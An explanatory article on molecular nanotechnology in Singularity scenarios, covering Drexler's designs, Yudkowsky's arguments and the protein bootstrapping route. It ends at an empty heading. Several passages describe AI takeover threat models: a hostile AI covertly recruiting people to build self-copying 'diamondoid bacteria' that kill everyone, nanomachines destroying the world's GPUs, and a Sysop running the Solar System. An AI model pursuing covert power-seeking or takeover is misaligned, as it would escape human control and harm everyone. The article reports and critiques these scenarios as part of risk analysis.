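# Nanotechnology in Singularity scenarios: how a superintelligence might perceive and transform the physical world

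## What does nanotechnology mean in a Singularity scenario?

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build complex objects to atomic specification with molecular machines. Nobody has yet built a general system for doing this, but the idea appears regularly in accounts of the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds emerge and humans can no longer predict the future. In many of these accounts, a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, soon acquires molecular nanotechnology and uses it to examine the world in fine detail and rebuild it. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out most of the proposed machinery, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to connect nanotechnology with the Singularity.

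### The Singularity and superintelligence

The current use of the word "Singularity" owes most to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, whether through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or changes to the human brain. These entities would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities in less time. Vinge took this step from the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. Vinge thought existing models of the future would be useless once greater than human intelligence existed, which he expected to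 happen between 2005 and 2030.

This definition does not include nanotechnology. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and thought that ordinary technical progress without it would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, likewise defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and added that it would still be a Singularity if nanotechnology were never developed.

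Kurzweil's version depends much more on nanotechnology. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay by the physicist Richard Jones, summarises Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts: full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, superhuman AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In this sequence, nanotechnology links a machine's intelligence to its control over physical things. The 2025 date has passed without full molecular nanotechnology.

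Writers also differ over how far above the human level a superintelligence stands. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of better quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Yudkowsky draws a similar line and also reports a rough numerical scale on which a superintelligence has a hundred or a thousand times human capacity. He notes that one desktop computer built with nanotechnology would be enough to reach that level. In some scenarios, then, nanotechnology is both something a superintelligence makes and the hardware on which it grows.

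### Building with molecules

*Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), the anniversary edition of a 1986 book, divides all technology into two kinds. Bulk technology, from flint chipping to microchips, handles atoms in large groups, while molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. A transistor in a 1980s chip contained trillions of atoms. Transistors are much smaller now, but chip factories still deposit and etch layers of material without controlling where each atom goes.

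The core operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chemical bond by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together at a chosen place. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules collide at random. A chemist influences the result through the ingredients, the temperature and the catalysts, but does not decide which molecule meets which. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen site on the workpiece. The push can also supply energy for a reaction that would not otherwise happen, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves.

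An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds things in this way. *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, a glossary from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, defines it as general-purpose. Drexler did not claim that assemblers could make anything, though readers have often taken "general-purpose" to mean this. Freitas and Merkle quote his caveat that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and they observe that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading.

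Living cells contain a natural machine of roughly this sort. The ribosome reads instructions copied from a gene and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* estimates that a human body contains a sextillion or two proteins (a sextillion is 10²¹), all made by ribosomes. The ribosome therefore shows that programmable construction from molecules is possible in at least one form. However, it works in water, and its products are flexible chains that fold up. Drexler's later designs use diamondoid, a stiff material with a dense network of strong bonds, like diamond. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* describes the intended products as motors and gears of diamond-like carbon. The existence of ribosomes doesn't establish whether physics allows machines of that kind to work.

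A nanofactory is a proposed enclosed factory in which many molecular machines build large products. In the 1992 design that Freitas and Merkle outline, small organic molecules enter in solution, and a first mechanism sorts and orients them. Mill-like machines then join them into small parts. Larger machines join those into bigger parts, and so on through ten stages, until an object of about a kilogram and 20 centimetres comes out roughly an hour after the start. With this scheme, called convergent assembly, no single molecular machine has to build something a billion times its own size.

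The unit for all of this is the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. A micrometre is a thousand nanometres.

| Object | Approximate width | Width counted in atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | 0.3 nanometres | 1 |
| Typical protein | 5 nanometres | 15 |
| Nanobot (hypothetical) | 100 to a few thousand nanometres | 300 to 10,000 |
| Bacterium | 1,000 nanometres | 3,000 |

The figures for the atom and the bacterium come from the Foresight Institute. If an atom were a marble one centimetre wide, the protein would be the size of a small melon and the bacterium would be 30 metres long. A nanobot, a hypothetical robot in the size range the table covers, could therefore be smaller than a bacterium and still have many parts. A cube of diamond one micrometre on a side contains about 180 billion atoms, and a design "to atomic specification" has to set the position of each one.

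### From Feynman's talk to a word with two meanings

Histories of the idea usually begin with a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on December 29, 1959. The published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), starts with miniature writing. At a reduction of 25,000 times, the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin. Feynman then imagined remote-controlled mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, which would make tools at their own scale and then a second set of hands a quarter of that size. If each set made ten copies of the next, six rounds would yield a million lathes, each about 4,000 times smaller than an ordinary one in each dimension. He ultimately wanted a billion tiny factories working in parallel, and he reckoned that a billion such lathes would need less than 2 percent of the material in one big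 lathe.

At the smallest scale, Feynman asked whether people could eventually arrange individual atoms as they wished, leaving out chemically unstable arrangements. He saw nothing in the laws of physics against it. He noted that machines do not simply scale down, because the attraction between molecules makes small parts stick together. He also joked that by the time physicists could assemble a molecule atom by atom, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything, making the achievement useless.

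According to the newsletter essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, hardly anyone discussed the talk until Drexler revived it in the 1980s. Feynman had proposed starting with machine tools and shrinking them, while Drexler, in a 1981 paper, proposed starting with biology's molecular machines and making them more machine-like. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide public under the name "nanotechnology" and described assemblers that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Time's 1999 article *The Engines of Creation* reports that people first dismissed this as science fiction, and that interest spread to research laboratories after an IBM team spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms in 1989.

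*Nanosystems* (1992), the technical sequel, begins with physical principles, with chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, energy dissipation, and mechanosynthesis, then covers components and whole systems. It also changed the 1986 proposal, in which assemblers would multiply by copying themselves. Drexler later wrote that further study had shown this approach to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop-sized factories would work better. Many retellings left out the factories and described only a swarm of self-copying robots.

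Meanwhile the word acquired a second meaning. Many scientists already worked on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors, and by Drexler's account, interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. In 2001 the United States launched a National Nanotechnology Initiative worth billions of dollars, and Drexler complains that its organisers excluded molecular manufacturing entirely. He was a party to that quarrel, so his explanation of their motives deserves some caution, but the shift in usage is not in dispute. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* says the word had come to mean little more than small-particle chemistry, and gives sunscreen, ski wax and a $420 face cream as examples. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* uses "radical" nanotechnology for Drexler's goal of nanoscale machines that operate with atomic precision, and "evolutionary" nanotechnology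 for the work that was then putting products on the market.

This distinction matters when reading about Singularity scenarios because government budgets and product sales labelled "nanotechnology" are almost all for the second kind, so they are poor evidence that the first kind is close. The first kind has still influenced real research. In the notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but has turned out wet and random, more like chemistry than clockwork. He no longer expects Drexler's machines to transform the world, but he thinks that without Drexler's vision, actual nanotechnology would have come later or not at all.

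### Vacuum tubes and mature nanotechnology

Yudkowsky uses the word strictly in the first sense. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he defines molecular nanotechnology as the ability to synthesise arbitrary objects to atomic-level specifications. He refers readers to *Nanosystems* for the technology's potential, but insists that the book gives only lower limits on it.

His main example is a mechanical computer that runs on "rod logic". It has no electronic switches. Diamondoid rods of up to a few thousand atoms slide past one another, and the position of one rod blocks or frees the next, which is enough to carry out logical operations. Signals travel no faster than sound does in diamond, but the distances are so short that a processor with a million of these interlocks could still execute about a billion instructions per second. A kilogram of such processors, a trillion of them, would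 draw 100 kilowatts and perform 10²¹ operations per second. For comparison, Yudkowsky multiplies the brain's 100 trillion synapses by 200 firings per second and rounds the answer up to 10¹⁷. The kilogram computer comes out about ten thousand times ahead. (The glossary also gives its volume as one cubic centimetre, which cannot be right for diamondoid: a kilogram of diamond fills nearly 300.)

Yudkowsky considers this machine the nanotechnological equivalent of a vacuum tube, the bulky glass component of the first electronic computers. Drexler had picked mechanical logic because engineers can analyse it easily, and a design chosen for that reason is unlikely to be the best possible. Yudkowsky uses "mature nanotechnology" to mean technology as far beyond rod logic as a modern optimised chip is beyond ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer of the 1940s. He expects it to include electronic computers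 near the limit of what matter can compute, machinery that tolerates errors, and nanobots of about 100 or even 10 nanometres, compared with about a micrometre at the earlier level. These nanobots would work in swarms and could manufacture things and reproduce in the natural environment, without a vat of prepared chemicals.

*Nanosystems* contains calculations that a critic can check, whereas mature nanotechnology is an extrapolation from the history of electronics, with no design behind it. Its smallest machines could not hold a rod-logic processor, which has a million interlocks, because even a solid diamond cube 10 nanometres on a side has fewer than 200,000 atoms. Nanobots of that size would have to receive instructions from outside or share the computing among many bodies. This doesn't refute the idea, since proteins of similar size do useful work without an onboard computer. But a scenario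 in which swarms multiply in the open depends on the extrapolation, and Drexler's calculations for an enclosed factory don't support it.

### Sensing the world and rebuilding it

Nanotechnology has two uses in Singularity scenarios, and Yudkowsky names both when he describes the Transition Guide, a benevolent AI above human level that carries humanity through the Singularity. The Guide would need nanotechnology, or some other tools, to perceive whatever state of existence comes afterwards and to manage the transition to it.

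His most detailed example of perception is a nondestructive brain scan, in which a superintelligence with mature nanotechnology would read every neuron and synapse in a living person's brain. He offers this as a thought experiment and doubts that such an intelligent AI would need the scan to understand someone. In Kurzweil's scenario, as Soft Machines describes it, brain scanning is a practical goal. Nanobots would travel through the bloodstream, repair the body cell by cell and read the state of the brain so that a computer could run the mind. The same technology would then rebuild bodies, brains and the surrounding world, molecule by molecule. The disassembler, a device defined in the Foresight Institute glossary, would both scan matter and physically change it, taking an object apart a few atoms at a time while recording its structure.

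Sensing and rebuilding have different requirements. A sensing machine has to get close to its object, usually without damaging it, and then send out what it has found. Feynman noted the need to send information out in 1959, when he passed on a friend's idea of a tiny mechanical surgeon that a patient could swallow. Rebuilding needs raw material, energy and an enormous number of machines.

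## Why do these scenarios give a superintelligence nanotechnology?

A superintelligence that runs on a computer can think and send messages, but it can't lift anything. To change the physical world it has to work through people or machines, and the case for nanotechnology starts from how slow today's people and machines would seem to it. Yudkowsky has made this case in several forms since 2001. Stripped down, it goes like this:

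1. A superintelligence would think far faster than humans do, so slow human hands would hold it back.
2. It would therefore have reason to seek rapid infrastructure, meaning ways of acting on the physical world that work much faster than human hands and human industry, and that don't depend on people.
3. Molecular nanotechnology is the fastest infrastructure of this kind that humans have analysed in any detail.
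4. A superintelligence could do at least as well as the best option humans have analysed, so nanotechnology is a lower bound on what it could do.

On this argument a superintelligence might never touch nanotechnology, but whatever it used instead would be at least as powerful.

### Fast minds and slow hands

The fullest version of this argument is Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The brain's fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse also uses more than a million times the theoretical minimum energy for a computation at room temperature. Yudkowsky concludes that physics allows a device that thinks like a human but a million times faster, without being smaller or colder than a brain. It would do a year's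 thinking in 31 seconds.

If this mind asks a technician to pick up a test tube, and the movement takes one second, the mind experiences a wait of eleven and a half days. A hand moving at a metre per second would appear to move at a micrometre per second. Yudkowsky compares this to a human civilisation locked in a box, which can touch the outside world only with mechanical arms about that slow. He thinks the people inside would put all their creativity into finding the shortest path to faster arms, and would immediately think of molecular nanotechnology, though he allows that there may be other ways.

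Nanotechnology could work fast enough to suit a superintelligence. Drexler's *Nanosystems* analyses molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million operations per second. For a mind sped up a million times, that is about one movement per subjective second, roughly the pace at which people use their own hands. Nanotechnology would also be easier to supply. A car factory needs thousands of precise parts from other factories, whereas the parts for a molecular machine are atoms, which are already precise and available everywhere. The machines could use them to make copies of themselves, so the infrastructure could grow exponentially. Yudkowsky argues that once an AI has such infrastructure, events run at the AI's speed rather than at human speed.

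The millionfold figure is for hardware that nobody has built. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a lower figure for existing computers, on which it says superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. The book's online supplement repeats this figure on a page called *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. At that speed, a one-second hand movement would feel like almost three hours, and a week would allow about 190 years of thought instead of 19,000. The argument still holds at the lower figure, but it would have much less force for a mind that ran at roughly human speed, however brilliant, because human hands wouldn't seem especially slow to it.

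A superintelligence that could get people to work for it might still prefer machines for their reliability. In an interview that Mayer quotes in a forum comment, Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. Many people would gladly work for the copies, and using human workers would probably be the fastest way to start. But the copies would want fast, reliable infrastructure, and once they had nanofactories they would no longer need the workers.

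These scenarios assume a superintelligence with goals that more physical power would serve. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring motive from capability, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy (a superintelligence could bake enormous cheesecakes, but it doesn't follow that it would). Drexler doubts that there would be a single striving mind at all. His conference talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) describes AI progress as a technology base that improves step by step as AI automates more of the research, with no central agent trying to become more capable. If Drexler is right, the people who direct the AI decide whether to pursue faster manufacturing. They might well do so, since companies already pay a great deal for faster production, and nanotechnology could then still arrive early.

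### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky's 2001 version of the argument centres on a benevolent AI, the Transition Guide. The Guide would be intelligent enough to influence the world in ways that no group of humans could. Yudkowsky thought that several "ultratechnologies", including nanotechnology, were probably within fairly near reach of such a mind, given the commercial laboratories existing at the time.

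He then sketched what the Guide would presumably do if it had risen from below human intelligence to far above it in a short time. The sketch has four steps:

1. The Guide creates nanotechnology by whichever route takes the least physical time.
2. It builds a Sysop, or turns itself into one. A Sysop (short for "system operator") is an AI that acts as a single underlying operating system for the whole Solar System.
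3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanobots, or with even smaller machines if technology allows them.
4. Everyone alive receives an offer. They can upload, which means moving their minds onto computers, and take a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or they can stay on the old Earth, perhaps only while they think it over.

The share is based on the world population at the time, about six billion. Without the Sun, it has roughly the mass of a rocky asteroid 70 kilometres across. Uploaded people could copy themselves so quickly that humanity could become poor within seconds, so Yudkowsky sketched a property law under which anyone creating a new person might have to give them a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power.

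Yudkowsky's explanation of why a benevolent AI would want to run the Solar System responds to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans live as software in "polises", computers a few metres wide that each hold trillions of minds or more. He saw two problems with a future of many independent polises. If each new superintelligence starts its own, one of them will eventually be an aggressor. And if defences are so good that aggression always fails, a cruel polis could torture its inhabitants and no one outside could stop it. He thought that one operating system underneath everything would prevent both, and he expected it to be unobtrusive. People could do what they liked with their own matter, but if they tried, say, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command would fail.

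The nanobots of the third step have a job to do in this design. To block that laser, the Sysop would have to notice what people were doing with matter almost anywhere and act on it in time, which calls for sensors and effectors spread across the whole inhabited region. (Whether any single system should have so much power is a separate objection, and a serious one.)

Yudkowsky wrote that programmers shouldn't choose this scenario, because a well-designed AI would adopt it only if the facts supported it. He conceded that all of his speculation might be as wrong as a forecast from a thousand or a million years ago. He also thought such material technologies were probably unnecessary, because a mind above human level would be enormously powerful without them. He used nanotechnology and ultrafast thought as "lower bounds on the Singularity". He was nearly certain that both were feasible, so he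 expected the Singularity to bring at least that much, and he set no upper bound.

### A placeholder for something better

The lower-bound idea explains why Yudkowsky's later writing describes nanotechnological scenarios in detail while insisting that the details don't matter. His chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic sorts ways of imagining a superintelligence into three families of metaphor and calls all of them unreliable. People can picture a human genius who files patents and makes money on the stock market, a civilisation from centuries ahead with molecular nanotechnology and interstellar travel, or a different species, related to humans as humans are to wolves, which can't understand how a gun works. Yudkowsky considers the comparison between species the closest, but it gives a writer nothing to describe, so the scenarios take their nanotechnology from the comparison with a future civilisation.

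The chapter also points out that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though listeners often find the detailed version more convincing. He acknowledges that this applies to his own examples. He says he doesn't know the shortest route to nanotechnology because he hasn't had aeons to look for it, and only then describes one possible route, through proteins that ordinary laboratories would make to order.

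In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known image, "diamondoid bacteria". These are hypothetical machines about as small as bacteria, made of diamond-like material, which copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. In the scenario, a hostile AI gets people to help make the first molecular machines without knowing whom they are working for. Later generations of machines spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this his lower-bound model of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence could kill everybody. In his view, proving that diamondoid bacteria can't exist therefore wouldn't show that people would be safe, because a superintelligence would have other options.

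The 2022 argument also uses nanotechnology to indicate how capable an AI would have to be if people built it deliberately and wanted to control it. Yudkowsky thinks that the developers of the first safe system would have to prevent others from building a dangerous one soon afterwards. His example of a strong enough action, which he doesn't recommend, is to send out nanomachines that destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. An AI capable of this would be dangerous if anything were wrong with its goals. It would also be difficult to train, because developers could not let it fail to build nanotechnology a million times while it learned.

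*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) moves the technical case for nanotechnology out of the main text and into an online supplement, which sets two lower bounds, one higher than the other.

The lower of the two is life. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps per second. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a micrometre wide that copies itself, and many strains double in ten to twenty hours. These examples show that such machines are possible. The supplement argues that evolution stopped well short of what physics allows. A mutation that gives a 3 percent reproductive advantage, which is a lot, needs an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Changes that help only in combination are also hard to evolve. If five genes are each present in 10 percent of a population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Proteins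 mostly keep their folded shapes through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and this weakness makes them easier for evolution to modify. An engineer, by contrast, can change many parts at once and choose stronger materials.

The higher bound is Drexler's *Nanosystems*. The supplement stresses that Drexler deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, and gives examples of later work that improved on them. Four years after the book, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a computer that would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the book had estimated, although their analysis was less cautious. The book also roughly sketches a manipulator arm that would have needed millions of atoms. A later attempt to specify such an arm atom by atom used 2,596 atoms.

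### How firm is the lower bound?

Pessimistic assumptions protect a calculation only against the errors they were chosen for. If Drexler overestimated the heat that a molecular computer produces, a real one would do better than his estimate. But generous margins for heat and speed don't help if the basic operation fails and a tool can't reliably place a reactive molecule on a diamond-like surface. The bound depends on this chemistry, most of which has been calculated but not yet demonstrated.

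A cautious assumption can also stop being cautious when someone reuses it in a different calculation. A note in the supplement gives an example. Robert Freitas, co-author of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimated how fast self-copying machines could multiply in the open, and took his result for the fastest possible rate. He had borrowed an assumption from *Nanosystems* that a single hit of radiation disables a machine, so his machines carried heavy shielding and took longer to copy. Drexler's assumption was pessimistic when the aim was to show that a machine could work at all, but it makes an estimate of maximum speed too low. The note concludes that Freitas's figure is neither an upper bound nor a lower one, but falls somewhere in between.

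Diamondoid bacteria have a similar problem. Algae show that a machine can live in the open on sunlight and air, and *Nanosystems* argues that machines made of diamond-like material could work inside a factory with a controlled supply of feedstock. A diamondoid bacterium would be made of that material but live like algae. This may be possible, but neither algae nor *Nanosystems* establishes it, so it is an extrapolation from two lower bounds rather than a lower bound itself.

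A larger gap lies between what physics allows and what people build, and knowing a physical limit doesn't establish when anyone will reach it. The supplement cites Feynman's 1959 talk as a success for this style of reasoning. Allowing 100 atoms per bit, Feynman correctly calculated that all the books in the world could fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. More than sixty years later, by the supplement's figures, the storage element in a large memory card is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds a fifty-seventh of the information. The supplement describes this as coming within three orders of magnitude, but the shortfall in information per unit volume is a factor of about 6,000, which is closer to four.

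Premise 4 doesn't address this gap. The argument goes from "physics allows it" to "a superintelligence could do it", and in most scenarios adds "within days or weeks". The supplement grants that early superintelligences might not be able to build technology near the physical limits. Its best guess is that they could, on the grounds that the problem is mostly one of thinking and that testing needn't take long. How much laboratory time a better mind could save is an empirical question that *Nanosystems* can't settle.

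Even if Drexler's analysis turned out to be wrong, biology would still set a lower bound on what nanotechnology can do, because ribosomes and algae already work. An AI that could design living systems as freely as engineers design circuits would have self-copying, solar-powered machinery without diamondoid parts. This machinery would be slower and weaker than Drexler's, but still far beyond anything people can build now. The argument that a superintelligence could acquire great physical power is therefore stronger than the argument that it could do so through diamondoid machines.

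### Could a superintelligence do without nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their guess about nanotechnology, in the supplement to their book, as not critical to their argument. The book's takeover story deliberately gives the AI no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision. They still expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology.

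Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has described how a superintelligence could use ordinary industry to act on the physical world. In Rodriguez's summary of his account for a podcast, superintelligent AI would eventually be held back by its inability to act physically, and would then put large resources into robotics. Car factories use components similar to those in robots, so they could switch to making robots, much as factories switched to military goods in wartime. Superintelligences in a data centre would control the robots as they welded and assembled. Until there were enough robots, AIs could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months. This is far slower than the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but it needs no new chemistry.

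Drexler himself has played down nanotechnology's importance. Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, reports that after four decades of disappointment, AI has made proteins much easier to design, which helps his 1981 proposal to start from biology's molecular machines. Yet he tells readers that they can set the subject aside for most purposes. Getting from designed proteins to atomically precise factories still requires several generations of materials and devices, and meanwhile advances in robotics, production capacity and automated research "all point in the same general direction". He considers AI pivotal and the physical technologies secondary. His view carries some weight because few people have a greater stake in nanotechnology's importance. But he is writing about how much AI could help humans accomplish large projects, so his remark doesn't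 bear directly on whether a hostile AI would need nanobots.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he thinks a sudden leap to nanotechnology is very unlikely to be the cause. He argues that by the time any AI can overpower humans that way, other AI systems will either have killed people by more boring means or have radically advanced human research and development, so the world will no longer resemble the one in the scenario.

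*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, and new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and races for resources in space arrive in rapid succession. In that scenario, nanotechnology would be one of several upheavals.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics go further and argue that defences would keep pace. They expect nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread across many companies and countries, so people would see attacks coming and prepare. One suggestion is that humans might have uploaded their minds by then and have no bodies for nanobots to harm. That example is weak, since uploading may be at least as hard to develop as the nanobots. The general point is stronger, because AI that designs weapons quickly can also design protection quickly.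 But protection has to reach everyone who needs it, and there would be little time for that if a century's worth of inventions arrived in a few years. Much depends on how far ahead the leading system gets. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of a few months with this technology could be decisive. If several rivals are only weeks behind, and some of them are on humanity's side, a surprise attack becomes much harder.

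Yudkowsky argues that a more familiar weapon, such as an engineered pandemic, can't replace nanotechnology in these scenarios, because the AI needs a way to keep building things after people are gone. An AI runs on computers, and people supply the electricity, spare parts and new chips. If it killed them before it had its own manufacturing base, it would soon shut down too. He again points to algae, which are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and suggests that a superintelligence could repurpose them to build the computing hardware it needs.

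This is a good reply to the pandemic example, but it doesn't single out nanotechnology, since robots could also provide a manufacturing base. Critics have pointed out that much of the world economy exists to feed, house and entertain humans, and that an AI would need to keep only a small part of it going. Yudkowsky at first answered that existing robots under moderately intelligent control could not rebuild a collapsed economy. He later accepted that a true superintelligence probably could do it, even with existing robots, so nanotechnology is no longer necessary to his argument if the AI is intelligent enough.

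Nanotechnology adds speed and concealment. Kokotajlo's robot economy takes months and involves converted car factories, large shipments of parts and many human workers, so governments would have time to notice it and perhaps interfere. In Yudkowsky's version, the first machines might fit in a single laboratory, and nobody outside it would have to know about them.

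## How would a superintelligence get its first molecular machines?

A machine that builds with atomic precision needs atomically precise parts, which ordinary factories can't make. The usual proposal starts with ribosomes, which cells already use to make proteins to a specified sequence. An engineer or AI would design proteins that fit together into crude machines, use those machines to build better ones from stiffer material, and repeat. Writers on nanotechnology call this bootstrapping. Drexler proposed it in 1981 as a research programme for human engineers, and Yudkowsky later suggested that a superintelligence might complete it in about a week.

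### Drexler's protein route

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, laid out the route in a four-page journal article. He expected the shrinking of ordinary manufacturing to fall short of atomic precision, because atoms handled in bulk cause more irregularities as devices get smaller. His alternative, which starts from biology, has four steps:

1. Engineers design new proteins, and ribosomes make them.
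2. The proteins have matching surfaces, so they stick together in the right arrangement without anyone placing them. (The ribosome itself, which contains more than 50 proteins, can assemble this way outside a cell.)
3. The resulting machines hold reactive molecules in position and join them at chosen sites. The products are compact solids with strong bonds running in three dimensions, rather than folded chains.
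4. Engineers make a second generation of machines from these solids. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures. The new ones could work at low pressure and in extreme heat or cold, with much more reactive molecules.

Drexler backed this up with a list of machine parts that cells already contain. Collagen works as a cable and microtubules as struts. The bacterial flagellum has a motor and a drive shaft, and the genetic system stores and reads a program, much like the controller of an automatic lathe.

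At the time nobody could predict how a protein would fold. What a protein does depends on the shape its chain folds into, so this looked like a serious obstacle. Drexler replied that engineers have an easier problem than scientists. Scientists have to explain whatever proteins nature contains. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds well enough to work, and random mutations seldom make a fold more stable, so natural proteins drift towards the edge of instability, where their shapes are hard to predict. Engineers can pick the easy cases. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a chain of 1,000 has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. (A random search would never find one at those odds, so the argument also needs design rules that lead to the predictable sequences. Drexler suggested some, such as placing charged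 and water-repelling groups where they would stabilise the fold.)

He was right. Ireland (2026), in *I think the only limit is our imagination*, describes how the biochemist David Baker's group wrote software to predict the shapes of short protein chains, then ran it backwards to find sequences for shapes they wanted. By 2003 they had designed a protein unlike any in nature, 17 years before AI could reliably predict the shapes of natural ones.

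Drexler concluded that anyone who thinks advanced molecular machinery is impossible has to defend at least one of these claims:

- People will never learn to design proteins.
- Proteins can't form complex machines.
- Protein machines can't build machines out of anything better.

He found all of them hard to defend. Cells are full of complex protein machines, so the claim that proteins can't form them is false. His answer to the claim about better materials is weaker. It relies on what organic chemists can already synthesise and on an analogy with enzymes, the proteins that hold molecules in place while they react. But no known organism uses proteins to build a machine from stiff, densely bonded parts.

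The closest natural examples are wood and bone. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It points out that plant enzymes make the building blocks of lignin, the heavily cross-linked polymer in wood, and that proteins guide minerals into place in bone. Proteins can therefore produce materials much harder than themselves. But the strong bonds in wood are much sparser than those in diamond, and no enzyme in a tree places each bond at a chosen position.

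Even if Drexler was right on every point, that would show only that the route exists. He warned twice in the article that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort involved.

### Yudkowsky's one-week version

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a much shorter route. He wrote that the ability to solve the protein folding problem would be enough to obtain nanotechnology, after whatever delay commercial laboratories need to turn a design into a finished protein. In his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2008) described an AI that uses its ability to solve protein folding to design a set of proteins, which laboratories then make. The proteins form a first-stage system that can take instructions from outside. This system builds a more capable second stage, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that the whole process might take about a week from when the AI could solve protein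 folding.

The chain was only an example, but the week shows what he thought the hard part was. For Drexler, designing proteins was the start of a long programme. In Yudkowsky's version, once the AI understands folding, the rest is more thinking, which costs a fast mind almost no time, plus a short wait for the proteins. That schedule has room for perhaps one round of physical work before the first machines have to function. (Whether any mind could design that well without repeated trials is a large question in itself.)

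### What happened when AI learned to predict folds

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier methods. *Protein folds vs protein folding* describes how such systems produce a structure at or near atomic resolution in seconds. The public AlphaFold database now holds more than 200 million predicted structures. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

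Yudkowsky counts this as a success for his way of reasoning, because people had doubted his claim that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and a system far below superintelligence then did most of it. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* reconstructs the argument: natural proteins fold reliably, and evolution has repeatedly found sequences that fold, so the problem must have some helpful structure that machine learning could pick up with enough data and computing power.

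He was right about the prediction, but six years later nobody has molecular manufacturing. This shows that the ability to predict folds is a poor sign that nanotechnology is near. It doesn't refute the one-week scenario, because that scenario concerns a superintelligence and AlphaFold can't plan anything.

Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI would presumably solve protein folding by understanding molecules extremely well, and that understanding would carry over to other molecular problems. AlphaFold 2 instead learned mostly from patterns in known structures. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because positions that tend to change together are often neighbours in the folded shape. Neither kind of evidence exists for a protein machine that builds with diamond-like material, because nature has no examples of one.

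The argument from evolution fails for molecular manipulator arms too. Evolution found kinesin and the flagellar motor, which is good reason to expect that AI can learn to design motors. But If Anyone Builds It also argues that evolution would be unlikely to find a manipulator arm even if one were easy to build, because the arm is useless until it is complete. If so, we can't infer from evolution's successes that such an arm is easy to design.

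### From shapes to working machines

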